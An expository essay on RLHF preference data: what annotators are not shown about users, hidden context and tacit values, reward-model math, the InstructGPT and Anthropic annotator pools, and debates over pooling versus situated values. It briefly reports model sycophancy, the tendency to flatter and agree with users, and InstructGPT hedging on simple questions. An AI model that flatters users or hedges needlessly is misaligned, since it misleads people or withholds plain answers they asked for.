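# How context of use and unstated values enter, or fail to enter, RLHF preference data

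## How people label preferences, and what they are not shown

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. People read several answers to the same request and mark which are better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. Training then adjusts the language model to write answers that score well. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to summarizing text, and by 2022 were using it to build general assistants that follow instructions.

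RLHF uses comparisons because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions behind the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that covers practice up to 2026. Comparing answers this way is called preference annotation, and the people who do it are called annotators. They are paid, and they usually judge answers to questions that someone else asked. They rarely know who asked, why, or what that person did with the answer, so they rely on their own assumptions.

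Researchers disagree about how much it matters that labelers don't see the context of use. Some think labels pooled from enough people are good enough. Others argue that values take shape only in particular situations, so a judgment made outside the situation misses them. Some treat the missing context as a statistical problem that better models can handle, while others doubt that many of the labels express a preference at all.

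### One prompt from start to finish

InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, has one of the fullest public records. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a sample prompt modelled on real ones: "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career".

Suppose a user types this into the Playground, the web page where OpenAI's customers tried out its models. Users saw a recurring notice that their text might be used in training. The researchers collected these prompts, dropped near-duplicates, kept at most 200 from any one account, and filtered out any that contained personally identifiable information. Most of the remaining prompts were short. Half of the 33,207 prompts for training the reward model had 64 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or a piece of one). Among brainstorming prompts, the category this example belongs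 to, the median was 36 tokens.

This eleven-word prompt is underspecified, meaning that the best answer depends on facts about the user or the purpose that are missing from the prompt. The user could be a nurse after ten years of night shifts or an engineer whose visa depends on their current employer, and the best five ideas for one would be poor advice for the other.

After training on sample answers that annotators wrote, the language model produces four to nine answers to each prompt. An annotator rates each answer from 1 to 7 and marks yes or no for whether it follows the instruction, would suit a customer assistant, gives harmful advice, and so on. Then she ranks them all. The published screenshots of the labeling interface have no field for who the user is or what the answer is for. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to infer what the user meant as best they could, and to skip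 prompts whose task was very unclear.

The software splits a labeler's ranking into pairs and drops any that she ranked as tied. Four answers give six pairs, and nine give thirty-six, before ties are dropped. Each remaining record contains the prompt, the answer she preferred and the answer she did not. The reward model trains only on these records, which include nothing else about the labeling session.

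No human takes part in the last stage. The software draws a prompt from a separate set of about 31,000, the language model answers it, the reward model returns a score, and the episode ends. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the language model towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. This process uses no information about whether the nurse tried any of the five ideas or whether they helped.

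### From choices to scores

The step from choices to scores rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. During training, each recorded choice carries a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave it. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty over all the records.

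The scores can predict annotators' choices well. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared predicted with actual choices. Reward models trained only on judgments of helpfulness were very well calibrated. When the formula gave an answer a 73% chance of being chosen, annotators chose it about 73% of the time. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments were slightly underconfident.

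But an accurate forecast of annotators' choices can be consistent with very different facts about users. A 73% share for A could mean that everyone mildly prefers A. It could equally mean that 73% of the annotators pictured someone like the nurse, 27% pictured someone like the engineer, and each group was certain. Both cases produce the same gap of 1. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, lists the factors this one number has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, taste, the annotator's psychology and culture, and the design of the screen.

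### Context of use, hidden context and tacit values

Three terms distinguish the gaps, and the career prompt can illustrate all of them. Suppose the annotator compares an answer listing ways to make the current job more interesting (find a mentor, start a side project) with one that suggests looking for another job, and prefers the first.

The context of use is who is asking, for what purpose, in what circumstances and with what consequences. In the nurse's case, it includes her night shifts and what she would lose by resigning. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) define a "situation" as a triad of the user, the AI system and the surrounding context at one point in time, and they concede that it contains a nearly infinite number of factors. No form could record them all, so any practical proposal has to specify the few that would change the judgment.

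Hidden context is anything that influenced an annotator's judgment but is missing from the training data. The term comes from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They write the value of an answer as u(a, z), where a is what the reward model receives and z is the hidden context. For example, z might include an annotator's regret about leaving a job last year. Her identity is hidden context too, because developers pool the labels anonymously. The question she was answering is also hidden if a developer merges data from people told to pick the helpful answer with data from people judging harm.

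A tacit value is an unstated standard that guides a person's judgment, often without their noticing it. The annotator may take for granted that people should find fulfilment in work, or that staying with an employer shows character. If asked why she preferred the first answer, she might well say it was "more helpful" and mean it. Arzberger and colleagues argue that people reason about values largely implicitly and need guided reflection or discussion to become aware of them, which a ranking screen does not provide.

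Context of use and hidden context overlap only in part. The annotator was never told that the nurse works night shifts, so this fact could not influence the annotator's choice and is not hidden context as Siththaranjan and colleagues define it. The annotator relied instead on a guess about the user. A statistical method may therefore find traces of that guess in the choices, but it cannot recover the nurse's actual situation from them. When users rate the answers they receive, their situation does influence their choices, but the reward model is not given that information, so it is hidden context.

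### Two documented annotator pools

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, selecting them with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The researchers checked how often candidates' flags and rankings agreed with the researchers' own, using a soft cutoff of 75%. The contractors then went through onboarding, received detailed written instructions (annotation guidelines), and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room.

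The guidelines changed over the project. Annotators were told to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The excerpt that Ouyang and colleagues printed comes from the final evaluations, so it is only indirect evidence of what annotators read earlier. Under its rules, a helpful answer should not assume context beyond what the prompt gives, such as by automatically taking "football" to mean the American game. In borderline cases, annotators should ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This rule is workable, and it puts annotators in the user's place while they keep their own needs and tastes.

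Bai and colleagues instead had their annotators, whom they call crowdworkers, hold the conversations themselves. At each turn a worker wrote a message, saw two replies, and picked one to continue the conversation. In the helpfulness task, workers picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The first round of collection produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, and later rounds added mostly helpfulness data.

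The researchers largely let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for looser control. They did provide some guidance through a pop-up with basic instructions, a longer page of worked examples, and advice over Slack. They told workers in one passage that a difficult personal situation might call for empathy, while a practical question calls for a concise reply. A worker can apply that rule because she knows which kind of message she meant to write, whereas an InstructGPT annotator reading the career prompt would have to guess which kind its writer meant.

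The Anthropic workers rated answers to their own prompts, not to someone else's, but they were not quite users either. They wrote for pay and often followed suggestions about what to ask. The Slack advice proposed, for example, rewriting a Reddit post in the style of a New York Times article, or asking for a very short answer and rewarding the model for complying. Having no real need for an answer can affect which one a worker prefers. Someone who needed a web page would probably have clicked the link, but workers often preferred replies with links that did not work, even though the instructions warned against invented websites.

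Both teams surveyed their annotators. The InstructGPT survey received 19 replies, from fewer than half of the team. Anthropic's received 115 from its general pool and 28 from its "select" workers, who regularly received high-priority tasks.

| Survey respondents | InstructGPT | Anthropic, general | Anthropic, select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who answered | 19 | 115 | 28 |
| Under 35 | 14 | 29 | 13 |
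| With a university degree | 17 | 74 | 20 |
| Largest ethnic group | Southeast Asian, 10 | White, 94 | White, 19 |

Of the InstructGPT respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or about four, four and three people. Ouyang and colleagues describe the group as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, which leaves out the Bangladeshis. The Anthropic figures are based on the number of people, not the number of labels they produced. When the researchers first chose their regular workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, so the select group's preferences influence the reward model far more than the larger column suggests.

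The agreement rates also differ. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, on roughly 320 examples where chance agreement would be 50%. Because these figures compare different pairs of people on different tasks, the gap does not show that one pool was better. OpenAI also hired contractors without the screening test, to see whether the model pleased new annotators. They agreed with one another slightly more often, at 77.3%, which suggests that screening for agreement does not explain the InstructGPT figure.

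### What drops out, and why

A human career adviser would want to know who is asking and what the list is for. She would ask what the person has already tried, what they know about other kinds of work, where they live and what they can risk losing. Later she would want to hear how it went. Almost none of this information reaches the annotator or the reward model. Some of it was never collected, and the developers removed some that they had.

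Information about what an answer was for, and what happened when someone used it, was mostly never collected. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators "don't have visibility into the contexts" in which people will see an answer. This is partly because the prompts came from Playground users, who were often developers trying something out, and the eventual reader might be a developer's customer whom OpenAI never dealt with. The researchers at first asked annotators whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions that annotators can answer from the text alone, such as whether it contained violent content. This made the labels more reliable, but a less direct measure of harm.

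Cost and speed account for other gaps. Most InstructGPT comparisons came from a single annotator, to save money, so the data seldom show when a second annotator would have pictured a different user and chosen differently. Annotators ranked up to nine answers at once to speed up the collection of comparisons. Written critiques would preserve some of the reasons behind a choice, but Lambert notes that they are harder to collect and that developers do not use them much.

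Privacy is the clearest reason for deliberately removing context. OpenAI wanted to keep its models from learning sensitive details about customers, but a filter for personal information probably removes the most from prompts in which people explain themselves. Account histories are a less obvious case. OpenAI had user IDs, and the reward model's training set averaged about five prompts per customer. It used the IDs to limit each customer's share of the data and to keep training and test customers separate, but it gave the reward model only the prompt and the answer. Ouyang and colleagues do not discuss including the account history as well. Both annotator surveys were anonymous, which protected the respondents but made it impossible to connect workers' backgrounds with their choices.

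Developers also remove information to make the records comparable. Anthropic's interface let workers indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. OpenAI dropped ties. A near-tie on the career prompt might have indicated that the right answer depended on the user, and both procedures delete it before training.

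In the standard quality check, as Bai and colleagues describe it, researchers label a small "golden" set, mix it into everyone's work, and score annotators by how well they match it and one another. This assumes each item has one right answer, so an annotator who correctly imagines a less common user scores lower. Anthropic tried having workers review each other's conversations and found the scores a poor guide to quality. Choosing between replies got harder as conversations became more sophisticated, so workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement. Because labels on richer, more personal conversations were harder for anyone else to verify, the team fell back on spot-checking how well people wrote.

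There is also an argument for having different people write the prompts and judge the answers. Lambert reports a question inspired by John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, about whether the same person should do both. The worry is sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them, because people may reward an answer to their own question for taking their side. An outside judge is less likely to do this, but also knows less about the context of the question.

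Some reasons for not showing labelers the context are stronger than others. Privacy justifies withholding a name, but a line saying what an answer is for often wouldn't identify anyone. Cost is a real constraint, but developers can spend more when the stakes are high enough. The golden-label habit is the weakest reason, because it follows from a choice about how to measure quality and would change if quality were measured differently.

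It is hard to tell from the original data how often any of this matters. Annotators marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. In the smaller set for which they wrote sample answers, they marked 0.9% of training prompts as "identity dependent". Both figures are probably too low as counts of underspecified prompts, since an annotator who takes her own reading for granted has no reason to mark the prompt. The marking was also incomplete because the fields changed during the project.

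### The place of human comparisons today

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of feedback for training. When software can check an answer, as with a mathematics problem or a program that must pass tests, developers can train on the result of the check. According to Lambert, they use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. The career prompt is one such case, so the judgments that still require preferences are often those that depend most on context. AI judges make some of these judgments too, for instance by applying written principles, as in *Constitutional AI* (2022). In the Manning edition of his textbook, Lambert describes AI-generated data as increasingly replacing human annotation.

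Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Companies clearly still buy human labels. He says that a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. Chat products also show some users two answers and ask which they prefer, though whether these choices are used for training or only for evaluation varies. Buyers and vendors still agree on detailed guidelines for each task, which outsiders normally don't see. What is publicly known about what annotators know about users, and what they are told to assume, therefore still relies heavily on two papers from 2022.

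## The view that pooled labels are good enough

OpenAI knew in 2022 that its annotators couldn't see what users wanted an answer for, and it trained on their labels anyway. There is a good case for doing so, because much of what makes an answer good doesn't depend on who asked. Where the user's situation matters, annotators will make different guesses about it, and their mistakes should largely cancel out if there are enough labels.

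### Answers that are better whoever asks

Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT, the model meant to improve on it, a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote a story. The researchers picked this prompt for display, but an annotator could rank the two answers without knowing anything about the user.

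Annotators can often tell from the text alone which answer is better. They marked 26% of the reward model's training prompts as containing explicit constraints, such as a limit on length. An answer that ignores the limit is worse for both the nurse and the engineer. Even on the career prompt, five repetitive ideas are worse for both than five distinct ones. This argument is weaker for open-ended requests, where two answers can both do what the prompt asks and still suit different people. Writing tasks and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts.

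Developers can also take their prompts from real use. Customers wrote about 80% of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, so most of the labeling effort went into real requests. These customers did not represent the general public, since for most of the project OpenAI chose them from a waitlist that began with its own employees. The prompts also leave out the situations behind the requests.

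Guidelines give annotators a common standard. Without one, some would reward detail and others brevity. OpenAI's evaluation guidelines, for example, counted it as helpful to write clearly and to answer the question the user meant to ask.

### How independent errors cancel

Suppose that each comparison has one answer that is better for the user, that each annotator picks it with probability p, and that annotators make their errors independently. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

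agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If they agree 65% of the time, p is about 0.77. Now take a majority vote of five such annotators. The vote is right if at least three of them are:

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)² ≈ 0.92

So annotators who disagree about a third of the time can still produce pooled labels that are right 92% of the time. At InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6%, the same formulas give an accuracy of about 84% for one annotator and 97% for five.

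Developers rarely pay for five labels per comparison, and most InstructGPT comparisons had only one. With only one label, the averaging happens inside the reward model, which trains on many thousands of comparisons. Correct choices on similar prompts can outweigh a mistaken one, as long as the mistakes don't follow a pattern that the reward model can learn.

Another version of the argument does not assume that there are right answers. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) treats the target as the share of a population that prefers A, and shows that the average of m independently sampled labels estimates this share with variance proportional to 1/m. If the true share is 73%, the typical error is about 20 percentage points with five labels and about 4 with a hundred. However, the annotators are drawn from this population, so more labels give a better estimate of what annotators prefer, which may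 differ from what users prefer.

### When annotators make the same mistake

Suppose instead that, for the career prompt, all five annotators imagine the same user, an office worker who could change jobs without much risk, and so prefer the answer that suggests looking for another job. All five are wrong for the engineer whose visa depends on her employer, and for the same reason. The other four labels add nothing to the first, and neither would fifty more from annotators who imagine the same office worker.

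Most pools probably fall between full independence and this extreme. The table compares two imaginary pools. In both, each annotator picks the pool's favourite answer 77% of the time, so any two annotators agree 65% of the time. In the first pool, the favourite is always the better answer for the user. In the second, the annotators picture the wrong user on one prompt in five, and the favourite on those prompts is the worse answer for the actual user.

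| Labels per comparison | Majority right, first pool | Majority right, second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 66% |
| 3 | 87% | 72% |
| 5 | 92% | 75% |
| Very many | 100% | 80% |

A developer who looked only at agreement rates could not tell these pools apart. The agreement formula has a second solution, p = 0.23, because annotators who are usually wrong agree with one another as often as annotators who are usually right.

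The 80% ceiling is a case of a general result. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance of a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Milder dependence between voters imposes no such ceiling, but it makes extra labels less useful. If the correlation between votes is γ, the share of n votes that go to an answer is only as steady as it would be with n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, five annotators are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand to about ten.

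In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) distinguish correlation among annotators from a shared lean in one direction, though they examine a different possible cause, the stress of annotation work. If a fifth of the labels come from people whose chance of choosing A has risen by 15 percentage points, the pooled share for A rises by 3 points however many labels the developer collects. Correlation doesn't change that shift, but it makes the estimate less precise. The same algebra applies when a fifth of the annotators picture the wrong user. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis without new data from annotators, and they note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

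*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten AI judges provided only 3.51 judges' worth of independent evidence, even when their verdict was unanimous. Human annotators may share fewer errors than models do, so this figure can't replace the missing one for humans.

Guidelines reduce individual differences by giving all annotators the same instructions, but an instruction can also mislead all of them at once. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that the result couldn't be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had instructed annotators to reward humility about what a model knows. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, hiring more annotators under the same guidelines would have reinforced the hedging.

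### InstructGPT's test on new annotators

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues checked whether they had merely fitted their model to the tastes of about 40 people. They hired more contractors from the same vendors, without the screening test, who produced none of the training data. Both the new and the original annotators then compared models' answers to prompts from customers who had contributed no prompts to the training data.

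The new annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. In the main results, annotators chose the largest InstructGPT model over a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

In a second test, the researchers divided the training annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose labels the models had trained on. Two training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted an unfamiliar annotator's choice almost as well as another annotator's label would have.

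These results are good evidence that the gains carried over to similar judges, but much weaker evidence that the answers suit users in different situations. The new annotators saw the same bare prompts and also had to guess who had written them. If both groups pictured the same office worker, the second group would have endorsed the first group's mistake. GPT-3 was also easy to beat, as the frog story suggests, and people who agree that InstructGPT is better might still disagree about two competent answers.

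Overall win rates can hide much disagreement about particular answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the two pools of annotators behind MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons among six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each comparison. On the 2,885 comparisons where each pool was unanimous, the pools chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, yet they ranked the six models identically. They diverged about as often when the models were far apart in overall quality as when they were close, which is some evidence against the claim that disagreement comes mostly from close calls.

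Both of Jha's findings are less firm than they first appear. Across the full dataset, the rate of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one handles ties and split votes. The rankings were identical partly because of luck and the small number of models. Jha estimates that switching pools would change the order of a ten-model list 86% of the time. He suspects, but did not test, that disagreement over individual comparisons also affects reward models, which train on each comparison separately.

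### Newer defences

Voting theory raises a different objection to pooling. If one answer would beat every other in head-to-head majority votes, a sound method should rank it first, but a reward model can instead favour the answer with the best average rank. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, show that this failure disappears if each comparison has only one label, or if the developer replaces several labels with the majority's choice. They argue that this helps explain why RLHF works so well in practice, since developers usually collect one label per comparison.

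The proof is about how closely the reward model matches the recorded labels. When only one person labels a comparison, her label is the majority label, and the reward model matches it even if she pictured the wrong user. Xiao and colleagues also find that RLHF fails a condition they call group preference matching, which concerns fairness across subgroups.

Other defences of pooling rely on giving reliable annotators more weight in the average. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each annotator has a number θ that multiplies the gap between two answers' scores. An annotator with θ = 1 follows the ideal model, and one with θ = 0 labels at random. For a gap of 1, an annotator chooses the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time at θ = 1, 62% at θ = 0.5 and 50% at θ = 0.

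In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that each comparison has an unobserved true label: A is better, B is better, or they tie. Each annotator has a three-by-three table showing how likely she is to give each label for each possible true label. The software estimates the true labels from the votes, uses them to estimate the tables, then re-estimates the labels using the tables to weigh each annotator's votes, repeating these steps until the estimates settle. An annotator's reliability is her average chance of giving the true label, which would be 0.33 for someone labeling at random. The mean was 0.646 on MultiPref and 0.617 on HelpSteer2, another public dataset. Training then gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree, so a 3–2 vote counts for less than a 5–0 vote.

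This usually beat plain pooling. With one common training method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref improved from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that scores answers against those of an older GPT-4 model. A few results were slightly worse, such as a drop from 78.2% to 77.1% for a Qwen model on the same test. Huang and colleagues tried no model larger than 8 billion parameters. HelpSteer2 also doesn't identify its annotators, so they had to use each label's position in the record as a stand-in for who gave it.

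This approach infers reliability from the labels themselves, so, like the golden-label check, it penalises annotators who correctly imagine a less common user. It also reduces their influence on training. Lowering θ misdescribes such an annotator, because it treats her choices as more random when she is choosing carefully for a different user. Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical device and doesn't imply a single correct answer. Their method still raised the share of ties on MultiPref from 12% to 29% and dropped those comparisons before training. Some were presumably noise, but others may have come from prompts where the best answer depended on the user.

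Disagreement also varies with the prompt, which a single score for each annotator can't show. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. The paper estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, are noisy, which assumes that each comparison has a right answer. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for mixed human and AI annotation, allows that judges may agree either because the label is correct or because they share a bias.

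### When pooling is enough

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many RLHF labels don't reflect genuine preferences, but they accept that pooling labels can work under three conditions. Annotators must understand the criterion in the same way, their views must be stable, and the interface must capture those views without distorting them. When these hold, disagreement is mostly random error. They consider it plausible that many tasks with a clear difference in quality meet all three conditions.

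Because annotators lack context, pooling also requires that, on each kind of prompt, an annotator is more likely than not to choose the answer that suits the person who asked. Annotators who agree on what "helpful" means, hold stable views and use a faultless interface could still all picture the wrong user. This condition holds whenever the same answer suits nearly everyone. It can also hold when users differ, if most of them resemble the person annotators imagine, but the pooled label then serves only those users. If 73% of the people who send the career prompt are like the nurse and 27% are like the engineer, the engineer still gets the nurse's answer, even if the pooling is perfectly accurate.

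A developer who must give everyone the same answer might reasonably accept this for a list of ideas, since the engineer can ignore the ones that don't fit. It is harder to accept for advice to resign, because she could lose the right to stay in the country if she follows it.

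## The view that values take shape in particular situations

Arzberger and colleagues argue that values such as helpfulness and fairness stay vague until someone has to act on them, and that their concrete meaning then depends on the situation. On this view, an annotator who doesn't know that the engineer's visa depends on her employer can't yet say what would count as helping her. They therefore dispute the assumption behind pooling, which is that "helpful" means roughly the same thing for everyone, so annotators who can't see the user's situation merely measure it with some error.

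Their criticism starts with the AI principles that companies and governments publish, typically including transparency, fairness and privacy. They cite research finding that such guidelines had a negligible effect on software developers' decisions. They think RLHF has a similar problem, because annotators must turn a general word like "helpful" into particular choices without knowing the circumstances in which someone will use the answer.

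### Knowledge from somewhere

The argument comes from feminist epistemology, which studies how ideas about gender, and the different experiences of women and men, affect what people come to know. In *Situated Knowledges*, one of the field's best-known essays, Haraway (1988) attacked "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere", the pretence that a scientist can describe the world without a body, a history or a position in society. She still wanted faithful accounts of a real world, and did not conclude that all accounts are equally good. She was also uneasy with colleagues who treated science as nothing more than a struggle for power. In her view, people who admit that they see only part of the world can be held to account for what they claim to see.

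Harding (1993) argued in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* that the usual standard of objectivity is too weak. Her alternative, which she calls "strong objectivity" in *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*, starts from the experiences of people whom a discipline has usually excluded, since outsiders have the distance to question its standards. This could matter for the five annotators who all pictured the same office worker. They can check one another's labels indefinitely without finding their mistake, while someone who has worked on a visa tied to their employer might see it at once.

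Arzberger and colleagues extend Haraway and Harding's ideas about knowledge to values. A physicist's background may affect which questions she asks, but it doesn't change the mass of an electron. To show that a value's content depends on the situation, Arzberger and colleagues need examples in which it does.

### What a situation includes

Arzberger and colleagues call the triad of user, context and AI a situation. The user brings experiences and a mood, and the context includes culture, friends and physical surroundings. The AI's tone and interface affect how the user takes an answer. For the nurse, the situation might include exhaustion after a week of night shifts, a friend who left nursing and regrets it, and a chatbot that sounds impersonal. She might want different advice after a holiday.

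An annotator is also in a particular situation. She is at work, perhaps on her fortieth comparison of the day, and nothing in her life depends on the answer. Removing the user's circumstances from the prompt therefore doesn't make her judgment neutral, because her circumstances still affect it.

### How values vary

People who agree that fairness matters may mean incompatible things by it. A follower of the philosopher John Rawls considers an arrangement fair if it makes the worst-off people as well off as possible. An Aristotelian wants like cases treated alike. Michael Walzer held that goods such as work and health each have their own principle of fair distribution. Arzberger and colleagues give the example of a statement blaming immigrants for all our problems. Some people consider it hate speech because it scapegoats a group, while others consider it a legitimate expression of frustration.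 An annotator picking the less hateful of two answers must use one of these interpretations, and the developer can't tell from her choice which one she used.

Even when people agree on what a value means, how they should fulfill it can depend on the situation. Suppose a bank and a hospital both want to protect the worst-off. The bank should be most careful to avoid false positives, where it approves loans that people can't repay, because the debt would make them poorer still. The hospital should be most careful to avoid false negatives, because a missed illness is hard to put right. People also express hatred in different ways. A racial slur is easy to spot, but politely suggesting that certain people don't belong in a community can be just as hostile.

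People also rank values differently. Two moderators may agree that a post is mildly hateful and still disagree about removing it, because one gives more weight to freedom of speech. With the career prompt, a nurse with savings might put her health above a steady income, while the engineer might put her right to stay in the country above enjoying her job.

These examples support different conclusions. The bank and hospital examples show that the right action depends on the facts, which defenders of universal values can readily accept. The dispute about immigrants suggests that the content of a value varies, but it varies between people, who could disagree about the same statement in the same situation. Telling annotators more about the user would help in cases like the bank and the hospital, but it wouldn't settle what counts as hate speech. The developer would still have to decide whose interpretation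 to use.

### What a single choice leaves out

A comparison between two answers shows which one the annotator preferred, but not why. Suppose someone asks for help with stress, and one answer is short and sympathetic while the other is long and practical. An annotator who picks the sympathetic one may have wanted comfort, or may dislike long answers.

More comparisons can separate these explanations. If she also prefers short practical answers to long sympathetic ones, her choices probably depend on length. This works because the data includes the text of both answers. But her mood is hidden context, so nobody can compare the choices she made when distressed with those she made when calm.

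Arzberger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case. A crowdworker asks a model for advice on dealing with stress and receives two answers, one with practical coping strategies and one with sympathy and encouragement. Unknown to the developers, she is under acute stress and wants emotional support, so she picks the sympathetic one. The reward model learns to score sympathy above practical advice, and the language model becomes more likely to offer sympathy to people who need practical advice.

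Suppose 100 workers compare a sympathetic reply with a practical one. Seventy choose the sympathetic reply because they want comfort, and 30 choose the other because they want practical help. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices would score the sympathetic reply about 0.85 higher, and training would push the language model towards sympathy for everyone who sends the prompt. If only 30% of real users want comfort, the favoured reply is the wrong one for most of them. If the developers had recorded what each worker needed, they would have seen two groups with opposite preferences.

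Arzberger and colleagues write that RLHF would treat the choice as a preference for empathy "in all situations", but this overstates the damage because the reward model also receives the prompt. It can learn that someone who can't stop crying needs comfort and that someone who asks for a revision timetable needs practical steps. The problem arises when the prompt doesn't make clear which the person needs. One worker's mood would also make little difference to a large dataset unless many others leaned the same way, and whether they do is an empirical question.

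### Why asking for reasons is not enough

Asking annotators why they chose as they did is only a partial remedy, because people often can't say. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, pointed out that a cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and may even have a mistaken theory of it. He distinguished between what people attend to and what they rely on while attending to it. A batter, for example, attends to the ball while relying on the bat, and misses if he looks at the bat instead.

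Polanyi found the same structure in judgments. Doctors recognise diseases partly by signs they can't fully list, so students have to learn diagnosis at the bedside as well as from textbooks. An annotator focused on which of two answers is better may rely on a brisk tone, or on a hint that the writer assumes the reader has savings, without noticing either.

An annotator's explanation of her choice may also be wrong. Polanyi describes experiments in which researchers showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects learned to expect a shock when those syllables appeared, but named the wrong ones when asked to identify them. An honest annotator could likewise choose consistently for one reason and report another, so developers should treat her written reasons as fallible evidence of her values.

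Polanyi thought people could put some tacit knowledge into words. For instance, studying the separate movements in a skill can help with training, though such studies are always incomplete. His examples concern skills and recognition, not moral values, so applying them to annotation is only an analogy, though a plausible one. Arzberger and colleagues reach a similar position from research on value elicitation, which studies ways to help people express what they care about. In one method, laddering, an interviewer keeps asking why something matters until the person reaches an underlying value. In another, people talk about photographs. Both methods take time and produce conversations, which are harder to use in training a model than rankings are.

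### Three proposals

Arzberger and colleagues suggest three directions for research, the first of which they call situated annotation. Annotators would record each judgment along with the situation and values behind it, so the stressed worker could note that she felt overwhelmed and wanted reassurance. Developers would recruit for variety in people's situations as well as their demographics. They would rely less on quality checks with a single right answer and instead compare annotators with others who are similar in relevant ways, although "similar" would need careful definition. After release, users would report their own situations, because developers have no access to those beforehand.

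Expressive instruction would carry this information into training. A single score can't show that comfort suits one person and a plan suits another, so Arzberger and colleagues propose several reward functions for different values and situations. They also want people to be able to inspect what these functions have learned. They acknowledge that nobody fully understands how well neural networks generalise from a limited set of judgments to new cases.

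With reflexive adaptation, the model would respond to the situation during use. It might personalise its answers, for example by addressing a patient formally if that makes them more willing to accept medical advice. Or it might look for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, an answer that people can accept despite having different values. Arzberger and colleagues don't choose between these two approaches. Personalisation could leave people hearing only what they already believe, while a search for consensus could stall or favour groups that are already dominant.

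### Which facts, and which rules?

The definition of a situation doesn't specify which of its countless factors to record. Fifteen yes-or-no facts about a user can distinguish 32,768 situations, about one for each of the 33,207 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model. A developer who treated each situation separately would learn almost nothing about any of them.

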